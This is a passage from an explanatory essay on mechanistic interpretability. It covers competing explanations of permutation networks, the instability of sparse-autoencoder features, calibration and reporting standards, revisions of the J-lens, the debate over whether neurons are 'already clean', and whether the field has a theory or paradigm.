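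Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on this task. When they removed the neurons that did not fit the coset pattern, accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two. On the coset account, any sum other than zero rules out the set, so turning negative sums into zero, as these neurons normally do, discards information. When the researchers made the neurons turn negative sums positive instead, the networks' loss fell, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

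Both papers passed peer review at the same conference, a year apart. Reviewers mainly judge whether the evidence in a paper supports its conclusion, and each paper contained plenty of support. Stander and colleagues addressed the conflict openly. They went through the earlier evidence point by point, and they thank Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". Most of that evidence fitted the coset explanation as well as the matrix one. They could not replicate the rest, and a reviewer would have had to redo the analysis to work out why.

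Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used a stricter test. They turned each explanation into a computer program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network:

1. Build an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
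3. Calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs of inputs for which the lead in step 2 is greater than the difference in step 3. The real network must be right on all of them.

An explanation passes if the guaranteed accuracy is high and the program runs faster than trying every input. On 100 newly trained networks, the coset explanation guaranteed an accuracy of 0%. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix explanation either, because it does not specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

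Their own explanation combines the two. In the most common case, the matrices permute five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, just as the permutations rearrange five cards. A neuron that uses these vectors has the properties both earlier teams reported. The explanation also answers a question raised by the first paper, which was why networks usually learn one matrix family rather than another of the same size. The family they usually learn needs only 25 neurons, while the other needs 100.

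The combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, many of which deviated from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to write the program for their rivals' explanation themselves, and they acknowledge that some of its assumptions may have been too pessimistic.

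### When the instrument varies

Two teams may also disagree because their tools do not give the same result twice. Sparse autoencoders start from random numbers, which are determined by a single number called the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the source of the earlier Llama 3 8B result, also describes autoencoders trained on a much smaller model, Pythia 160M. The training runs differed only in the seed, and even the order of the training data was the same.

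To compare two features, they calculated the cosine similarity of their directions:

*cosine similarity = (d₁·d₂) ÷ (length of d₁ × length of d₂)*

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two features counted as a match if their similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a match is unlikely to arise by chance. Only 42% of the features in one autoencoder had a match in the other. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

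Some of these unmatched features looked sensible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test rated its description as accurate. The closest feature in the second autoencoder responded to letters inside longer words, often in other languages. A team that had trained only the second autoencoder would not have found the country-name feature.

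*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature from one reappeared in about 75% of the others. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never, and the unstable ones, which almost never reappeared, mattered much less to the model. Removing them did little damage, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features. Descriptions of the unstable features also tended to be superficial. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

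However, the unstable features were not just noise, because as a group they covered much the same region of the activations in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same field with grids at different angles, and none of their grid lines will match. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with features they had chosen. The autoencoders found the right region but not the individual features.

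### When several explanations fit

Even with a perfect instrument, a network may have more than one good explanation. Suppose a network has to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, *A* and *B*, is 1, and 0 otherwise. It has three neurons with the values *A*, *B* and *A×B*, and its output is *A + B − 2AB*. Two researchers could describe it like this:

*(A + B − AB) − AB*, or "at least one input is on, minus both are on"

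*(A − AB) + (B − AB)*, or "A is on without B, plus B is on without A"

Both formulas are correct for all four combinations of inputs. Each researcher can train a probe that finds her intermediate values in the activations with perfect accuracy. If she changes one of these values and keeps the other fixed, the output changes exactly as she predicts. Neither account is wrong, so no further experiment on this network would rule one out.

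Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that mechanistic interpretability often allows more than one explanation of the same behaviour. Several circuits can reproduce the behaviour equally well, and so can several higher-level descriptions.

The permutation networks are partly such a case. All 100 of Wu and colleagues' networks had both the matrix property and the coset property, so a researcher who looked for either one would have found it every time. Intervention experiments can also fail to separate the explanations. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not apply, and the results went in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but the results were only weak evidence for it.

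A second team can therefore replicate every measurement in a paper without confirming its explanation. To confirm the explanation, the team needs an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. If no such experiment exists, as with the two formulas, the teams should probably stop arguing and use whichever description is more convenient.

### When experimenters choose different settings

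Researchers also make many choices before they measure anything, such as which prompts to use for activation patching, how many of an autoencoder's features may be active at once, and how much text to train the autoencoder on.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) compared training runs on Pythia 70M and counted a feature as stable if it had a close match in each of two other runs. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data for autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and matched their features to those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens.

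| What the researchers varied | Setting | Features with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Features active at once (Lim and colleagues) | 64 | 64.2% |
| | 128 | 55.7% |
| | 256 | 3.4% |
| Training text (Ghosh and colleagues) | 5 million tokens | 2% |
| | 50 million tokens | 29% |

The usual quality checks do not always reveal the problem. An autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens had reconstruction close to that of the full autoencoder, but only one feature in fifty matched. Researchers who want good reconstruction can save a lot of money by training on less text, but they should not expect another team to find the same features.

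Training several autoencoders to see which features recur takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict each feature's stability from six measurements on a single run. They used the same kind of score as AxBench's detection test, where guessing gives 0.5. All six measurements together scored 0.869, while the obvious candidate, how often a feature is active, scored 0.610 alone. The best single measurement was how closely other features' directions surround a feature's own. The researchers had expected isolated features to be more stable, but found that closely surrounded ones were.

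The prediction worked nearly as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it at first scored 0.414, worse than guessing, because one of the measurements varied 142 times as much as in Pythia 70M and outweighed the others. Rescaling the measurements to their typical size in GPT-2 raised the score to 0.772. With this correction, researchers could publish an estimate of stability with every feature, much as manufacturers print a tolerance on a resistor.

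### Calibrating against known answers

Engineers settle many disagreements between instruments by testing each instrument on a known quantity. To calibrate a pressure gauge, a technician puts weights on a piston of known area. Ten pounds on a tenth of a square inch produces 100 pounds per square inch. If the gauge reads 103, she records an error of 3 at that pressure and repeats the test across the range. She also checks that the gauge reads zero when there is no pressure.

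Interpretability's closest equivalent to the known weights is InterpBench, a public collection of small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. InterpBench trained each network to carry out a circuit designed in advance, and to keep the components outside that circuit from affecting the output. If the circuit has 10 components and a circuit-finding method returns 12, of which 8 are right, the method has missed a fifth of the circuit, and a third of the components it returned are wrong. No one can calculate these error rates for a circuit in an ordinary language model.

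Designed circuits are probably tidier than those that networks learn. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviours in large models often depend on several redundant pathways, and a method that does well on one clean circuit may miss most of them. Researchers have also planted faults in larger language models for others to find, but those who planted them know only what they trained the model to do, not which components do it.

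Networks with random weights provide a baseline for interpretability methods because they have learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* made this kind of control well known, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to the whole field. The latter title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. An analysis that tests 50,000 points, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, will flag about 50 of them by luck. Similarly, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can give plausible explanations of random networks.

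Unlike a dead fish, a random network still responds to its input, so a probe may correctly detect that a sentence contains a certain word. The control therefore shows how much of a result comes from the text and the method, and researchers can attribute only the excess to training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, with a stated margin of uncertainty. The permutation papers lacked such a test until the third team supplied one.

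### Three versions of a lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, shows how quickly an instrument can change while people are using it. Anthropic researchers introduced it in 2026 to read out the concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the final layer changes when someone slightly changes a number in a middle layer. The researchers average these tables over many prompts and positions to get a single table *J* for each layer. To read an activation *a*, they calculate

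*J × a*

and pass the result, after rescaling, to the part of the model that normally turns the final layer into words. The words at the top of the list are those that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In the middle of the question about the capital of the country that uses the yen, a good reading would be "Japan".

Barez and colleagues list some known limits of the lens. It reads single tokens, so "photo" might mean a photograph or be the start of "photoperiodism". It also works only in part of the model, from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readings are noisy, and later ones mostly repeat what the model is about to output.

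A revision called the R-lens changed how researchers calculate the rates of change, to improve readings in early layers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced another revision, the J++ lens. The original lens gave every position in the training text equal weight, but some were noisy enough to spoil the average. The J++ lens sorts the activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and combines the tables with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also keeps the R-lens's improvement and filters out spurious words. In Anthropic's tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

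Such tests depend on questions for which researchers can name the intermediate step. That step is a weaker reference than a known weight on a piston, because a model might answer "Tokyo" without representing Japan. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague presents at a lab meeting, and it has released the code and the lenses so that others can try them.

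Instruments ordinarily improve as people find and remove sources of error. When Durand and Lesley improved their correction for friction, they could say how much their published efficiencies had changed. A researcher who published readings from the first J-lens also needs to know how many of those readings the J++ lens would change. Until she knows, she should at least report which version she used.

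### Proposals for common checks

Three papers from 2026 propose standards for the whole field. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They give the example of a neuron that seems to make a translation model choose the masculine form for "doctor". If every doctor in the test sentences is a man, the neuron may be responding to doctors or to men, and it would be evidence of bias only if it responds to doctors. To find out, a researcher has to try sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not. A predictive claim would also let researchers identify untested inputs on which the model will fail.

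Lee and colleagues think steering with autoencoder features often falls short of these standards. A feature may affect several behaviours, work on one input but not on a similar one, or be only one of several features with the same effect. They cite a feature for refusing requests that was found in chat conversations and did not carry over to ordinary web text.

Barez and colleagues turn such principles into measurements in five areas.

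| Area | What researchers should find out |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of changing it |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the components account for |
| Stability | Whether the result holds with other seeds, settings and wordings |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
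| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people predict the model or repair it |

Most of these areas come with formulas. If *M* is the model's performance, for example,

*necessity = 1 − M(model without the components) ÷ M(whole model)*

*sufficiency = M(components alone) ÷ M(whole model)*

Researchers should compare both with the results for randomly chosen components, and report results in all five areas, not just the favorable ones. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that this is expensive, especially the studies with human participants, and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

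The permutation dispute is a good test of the scheme. The coset account would have done very well on sufficiency, since the coset neurons alone kept accuracy at 98% or more in every network. It would also have done well on stability, since the pattern appeared in all 128 networks. Yet the account was incomplete, and the scheme might not have caught this, because none of its five areas requires a comparison with a rival explanation. Adding a comparison with explicit alternatives, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, would fill the gap.

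*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with the same dispute and proposes a public platform to collect failed replications and criticisms. Many of these never become papers and are scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages, where outsiders can't find them. Experts would turn the recurring lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would record which evidence each claim depends on, so that when an experiment fails, people could see which other claims are in doubt.

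Other fields have standards for reporting experiments and rating evidence. In biology, the MIAME standard sets out the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. In medicine, the GRADE system rates how much confidence a body of evidence deserves. Interpretability could adopt something like MIAME more easily than something like GRADE, because researchers can agree on what to report before they agree on what counts as good evidence. For a sparse autoencoder, the report would have to include the seed, the number of active features, the amount of training text and the rule for matching features.

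Lan and colleagues warn that guidelines "should not serve as definitive checklists of correctness". A study can meet every guideline and still be wrong, and readers may trust it too much because it met them. Lan and colleagues also advise against relying on an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

None of the three proposals has become standard practice. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues described Lan's proposal and a similar one as "largely conceptual". Their own scheme appeared in the same survey, so other teams have had little time to try it. The proposals are also not independent, since Fazl Barez is an author of all three and Lan and Oozeer also worked on the survey. Existing benchmarks such as MIB and SAEBench already cover parts of the survey's scheme, mainly causal validity.

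Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for a match, a convention that has spread by imitation. But an autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for writing it back into the activations. Paulo and Belrose apply the threshold to both, while the other two teams apply it only to the second. Their percentages are therefore not comparable, though readers can learn this only from the methods sections.

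## Does interpretability need a scientific theory first?

In the permutation dispute, all three teams could use mathematics completed long before anyone trained a network. Language models have no such theory, and some researchers think interpretability will stay confused until someone develops one. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues that the field needs a clearer account of what computation in a network consists of. For example, researchers talk about circuits but have no agreed way to tell where one ends and another begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius used to regard this as a detail to settle later and now considers it the main problem.

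The opposite view is that people can build reliable tools first and explain them afterwards, as Durand and Lesley did with their propeller charts.

### Wings and engines without an explanation

In 1937 David Davis, an independent inventor, offered Consolidated Aircraft a wing profile generated from his own formulas. He could not give the company's engineers an aerodynamic reason why the shape should be good. Consolidated paid for a wind-tunnel test at Caltech, and the wing did so well that the staff checked their equipment before they believed the result. The company used the wing on a flying boat and then on the B-24 Liberator bomber. American factories built more than 18,000 Liberators. The episode is another case study in Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*.

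Researchers later found that air flowed smoothly over more of the Davis profile than over most wings of the time, which reduces friction. Davis had not aimed for this. The Liberator's wing was also unusually long and narrow, which lowers drag whatever the profile, so it is hard to say how much his formulas helped. Consolidated could use the wing without knowing why it worked, but another company that wanted to improve on it would not have known which features to keep.

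Engineers improved steam engines for more than a century before there was a general theory of heat engines. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful mine engine in 1712. In the 1770s Smeaton roughly doubled the work such engines did per bushel of coal by testing different proportions on a small experimental engine. James Watt saved more coal by adding a separate condenser, so that the engine no longer wasted heat by cooling and reheating its cylinder at every stroke. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory in 1824, and he still believed that heat was an indestructible fluid. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) cites steam as a case in which the technology came first and prompted the science of thermodynamics.

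In its later form, Carnot's theory gave engineers something that Smeaton's tests could not, an upper limit for every possible engine:

*greatest efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)*

The temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 40 °C (313 K), no engine can turn more than 16% of the heat into work. Heating the steam to 180 °C raises the limit to 31%. A mine owner who knew this could dismiss an inventor who promised 25% from the cooler engine. He would also know that hotter steam was worth the trouble, as some builders had already found by trying it.

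Interpretability has tools that work without much theory, such as linear probes, but it has no known theoretical limits on what its tools can find. When a sparse autoencoder fails to find a concept, nobody can tell whether a better one would find it or none could.

### A theory that favoured the wrong wing

A theory can also mislead engineers, even if its mathematics is correct. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes an example from his years as a research engineer. Between 1946 and 1948, he ran one of the first two American supersonic wind tunnels large enough to test aircraft shapes.

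In January 1946 Allen Puckett of Caltech published calculations of the drag on triangular wings at supersonic speed. He assumed that the wing disturbed the air only slightly and that the air flowed without friction. His wings were thickest along a ridge and sloped down from it to the front and back edges, and he wanted to know where the ridge should go.

At supersonic speed, a disturbance at one point affects only the air inside a cone behind it:

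*sin(half-angle of the cone) = 1 ÷ Mach number*

The Mach number is the speed divided by the speed of sound. At Mach 1.53, the half-angle of the cone is about 41 degrees. Moving the ridge forward on a triangular wing makes the ridge slant back more sharply. Once it slanted more sharply than the edge of the cone, Puckett's calculated drag fell to a low minimum. This suggested that designers could greatly reduce drag by putting the ridge near the front.

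Vincenti's team tested 19 related wings at Mach 1.53, including two that bore directly on Puckett's prediction. One had its ridge 20% of the way back from the front edge, and the other at 50%. Both had more drag than Puckett had calculated, as expected, since real air has friction. But the wing with the forward ridge had *more* drag than the other.

The engineers suspected the boundary layer, the thin layer of air next to the surface in which friction matters. It is usually smooth (laminar) at the front of a wing and turns chaotic (turbulent) further back, and a turbulent layer causes much more friction. Nobody could reliably predict where the change would happen, so the team calculated the total drag for a completely laminar layer and for a completely turbulent one. The forward-ridge wing's drag was slightly above the turbulent figure, and the other wing's was about midway between the two.

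Vincenti then found a British report in the laboratory's library that described a way to see the change, based on the fact that a wet surface dries faster under a turbulent layer. His team spent about a month adapting the method to supersonic flow. They sprayed the models with black lacquer, coated them with a liquid that was mainly glycerin, and ran the tunnel for up to 20 minutes. Then they dusted the wings with talcum powder and blew on them. The powder stuck where the surface was still wet, which marked the laminar areas.

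| | Ridge at 20% | Ridge at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure drag in Puckett's theory | Lower | Higher |
| Total drag in the tunnel | Higher | Lower |
| Share of the surface with laminar flow | About a quarter | About three quarters |

Puckett's theory helped explain why the recommendation drawn from it failed. The theory gave the pressure at each point on the wing, and engineers knew from slower aircraft that a boundary layer tends to stay laminar where the pressure falls from front to back and to turn turbulent where it rises. On the forward-ridge wing, the pressure rose over a large area behind the ridge. That rise reduced the pressure drag, as Puckett had calculated, but it also made the flow turbulent, which increased friction drag by more than the pressure drag fell. Designers could keep using the theory for pressure drag as long as they estimated friction separately.

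### The theory behind sparse autoencoders

Interpretability has acted on a theory of its own. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by packing unrelated concepts into the same ones. A network with two neurons could store three concepts like this:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 1 | 0 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

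To read a concept back out, a later part of the network multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's number in the concept's row and adds the results. If a text is only about rivers, the activations are 1 and 0. Rivers scores 1, and tennis and taxes both score −0.5. The network then sets negative scores to zero, so only rivers, the correct concept, still has a score above zero.

If the text is about rivers and tennis, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87. Each concept then scores about 0.5, half of what it should. If all three concepts occur together, the activations cancel and the network loses all three. The arrangement therefore works well only for concepts that rarely occur together, as is true of most pairs.

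A researcher who looked at neuron 1 would find that it responds to three unrelated topics: rivers, tennis and taxes. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Superposition implies that she should recover the three directions and interpret those instead of neurons. The theory gave researchers a reason to build sparse autoencoders, which recover such directions.

Early measurements seemed to support this. Researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity, according to the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. But a low score could also mean that the explanation was poor.

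### "Already clean"

Nick Cammarata started that GPT-4 project at OpenAI and had earlier helped make the case for superposition. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the founding evidence.

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination.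 He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

He also retrained InceptionV1. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. He kept the size and training data the same but added improvements that designers have since made to such networks, and found 99% to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If superposition had made the original neurons hard to interpret, neurons in the smaller versions should have responded to more unrelated things.

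For language models, his main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new patterns derived from earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

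Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the 90% figure. It depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. He kept the number because early reviewers wanted at least a rough one.

One of his own examples shows a weakness in his method. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions until he noticed that it often activates before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier words. He is probably right about this neuron. But a researcher who keeps re-examining exceptions until she finds a connection will end up with few exceptions, whether or not the network has a tidy structure.

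Goodfire's technical paper, published in November, relies less on such judgments. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set out three ways in which neurons could have turned out to be a bad unit of study. They might have no identifiable roles, respond to inputs too varied for a short description, or resist descriptions precise enough to predict them. The researchers tested each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

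- They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model they studied, and its loss rose by 2.9%.
- They grouped each neuron's roles by the circuits it takes part in. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- They gave written descriptions of neurons to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, compared with random text.

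The last comparison is fairly easy because random text seldom comes close to a neuron's subject, so even a vague description would do well. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations word by word, and the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that served two unrelated concepts might be expected to add both whenever it fired, because it always adds the same direction, scaled by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the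 password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap read the directions with the J-lens, so its known limits also apply to their result.

### Labelled parts and understood models

MIT Technology Review reported that three well-known researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and said the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports Nanda's complaint that the claim stretches the word "readable"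 too far. Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labelling individual parts is much easier than explaining what they do together.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 2026) gives some idea of how much work remains. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models has to keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to Goodfire's 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which supports the idea that larger models are sparser. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons in total, so it needs far more of them. The table gives the results for ordinary models, in which every neuron is available for every token.

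| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an engineer who wanted to know why the largest Gemma 3 model produced one word would start with up to 286,000 labels. Most of them probably have little to do with that word, but she would still need a way to find the few that matter.

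The same study questions some of Goodfire's evidence. Goodfire used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Goodfire's figure left out one expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Nobody has checked whether this is also true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

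The choice of test texts also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) assesses Goodfire's results against the field's original aims, which included predicting harmful behaviour before it appears in use. A neuron's description may fit ordinary text well but fail on the strange inputs that produce such behaviour.

### An experiment that could decide it

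inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure. A simple recount may not settle much, because two teams with different ideas of "one job" would get different numbers from the same neurons. The theories disagree more clearly about *which* concepts share a neuron. Under superposition, the grouping is close to arbitrary. Under recursive generalization, the concepts should be related.

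Researchers could test this by choosing neurons at random from several models and sorting the texts that activate each one into groups. A judge would then see two groups, either from the same neuron (a real pair) or from two different neurons (a shuffled pair), and decide whether they are related without knowing which kind of pair it is. The shuffled pairs would show how often an imaginative judge finds something in common, such as a V shape, between any two things. Suppose the judge finds a connection in 70% of the real pairs. If the figure for shuffled pairs is 65%, people are mostly inventing connections, and superposition still looks plausible. If it is 10%, Cammarata is largely right.

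A second test would use networks that differ only in their random starting point. If the packing is arbitrary, a concept should share its neuron with different concepts in each network. If neurons grow offshoots, the same combinations should recur more often than chance. Researchers could also train small and large language models on the same text, as Cammarata did with InceptionV1, and have judges rate the neurons without knowing the models' sizes.

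Proving Cammarata right would not rule out superposition. Each layer of a language model reads from a running total of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons, so concepts may have to share dimensions even if every neuron is clean. The original justification for sparse autoencoders might therefore still hold for those trained on the residual stream, even if it no longer held for those trained on neurons. Conversely, mixed neurons do not prove superposition, because a network could store only two concepts in two neurons and still use both neurons for both concepts.

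### A mechanics of learning

Cammarata's recursive generalization is a claim about how neurons change during training, and a general theory of training ought to be able to confirm it or rule it out. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging, and they call it learning mechanics. Training repeats one simple step an enormous number of times:

*new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the error*

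Training adjusts each weight using the slope of the error, which is how much the error would change with a small change in that weight. Researchers know this rule exactly and can record every weight and activation, an advantage few scientists have. They still can't predict what training will produce because so many weights interact and the training data is so complicated.

Simon and colleagues point to five kinds of progress toward a theory: simplified networks that mathematicians can solve completely, useful limiting cases such as infinitely wide networks, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and patterns that recur across different models. They compare the empirical laws to Kepler's and Boyle's, which described planets and gases accurately before anyone could derive those laws. They want the finished theory to make numerical predictions and have clearly stated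 limits.

Proponents of learning mechanics expect it to become the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability to become its biology, with each supporting the other. Theory could identify the variables that matter in large models. It already lets developers carry some training settings from a small model to a large one, which is close to the scaling rule that interpretability lacks. Interpretability researchers can give theorists regularities to explain, such as how a neuron that responds to "iy" comes to respond to "do it yourself", and can check whether the theorists' simplified networks resemble real ones.

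The theory would leave much of the practical work undone, just as Carnot's limit can show that an engine wastes too much heat but not which valve is leaking. Simon and colleagues say it mainly describes broad averages and favours accurate predictions of typical behaviour over guarantees about the worst case. But an engineer checking a particular model for deception is looking for a rare exception.

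### Does the field have a paradigm?

Arguments about theory in interpretability often turn into arguments about whether the field has a paradigm. Thomas Kuhn made the term famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm is a set of shared concepts and exemplary achievements that scientists use to decide which problems to work on and what counts as a solution. Under a paradigm they do "normal science", solving puzzles without debating the foundations. If too many results do not fit, the field enters a crisis and may adopt a new paradigm. Before its first paradigm, a field consists of rival schools that each build their own foundations.

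Many interpretability researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, disagreed in 2025, arguing that the field has already had two waves of work. The first treated neurons as the basic units, and the second built on superposition and sparse autoencoders. He thinks the second has run into problems and hopes for a third, based on splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations.

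The autoencoder years fit Sharkey's description well. Hundreds of researchers shared a basic unit, an instrument and a list of puzzles such as duplicate and split features, and the disappointing results on practical tasks look much like Kuhn's anomalies. Those who call the field pre-paradigmatic can reply that a real paradigm should have settled what the basic unit is. Goodfire is proposing to go back to single neurons, well over a decade after the early studies of them. Tigges and colleagues use Kuhn's vocabulary when they complain that researchers who work with learned features have to transform the model before normal science can begin.

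An engineer who needs a tool has little reason to care whether the field is called pre-paradigmatic or in crisis. The production probes at Google and Anthropic depend on neither theory of neurons, and a better theory would not change their measured error rates. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Google DeepMind team had already turned from full reverse-engineering to practical problems by December 2025. Neurons can also be useful before researchers agree on a theory of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do, though they usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

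The choice of theory matters more to people who decide which instruments to build. Because of the theory of superposition, researchers put years of work and a great deal of computing into sparse autoencoders. If Cammarata is right, some of that effort went into untangling neurons that were readable all along. Vincenti quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi on this risk. Polanyi wrote that research serving a technology can look just like pure science but would "lose all interest" if the technology stopped being useful.

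Researchers can limit what they lose when a theory is abandoned by recording results in terms that do not depend on it. Smeaton rated steam engines by the weight of water they could raise one foot with a bushel of coal, and his figures kept their meaning after physicists gave up the idea that heat was a fluid. Similarly, a probe's false-positive rate on a published set of prompts will mean the same thing whichever theory of neurons turns out to be right, but the meaning of the number of live features in an autoencoder may depend on the theory.

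## Has interpretability changed any decision about a real model?

The probes at Google and Anthropic are used to help select which conversations get a second check, so interpretability already affects many small decisions every day. It is much harder to find cases where it influenced larger ones, such as whether to release a model or how to retrain it. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, Stephen Casper (2023) complained of a wide gap between the field's research and its engineering uses. He asked, if people wanted interpretability to help make powerful AI systems safe, shouldn't its tools be more useful on real problems by now?

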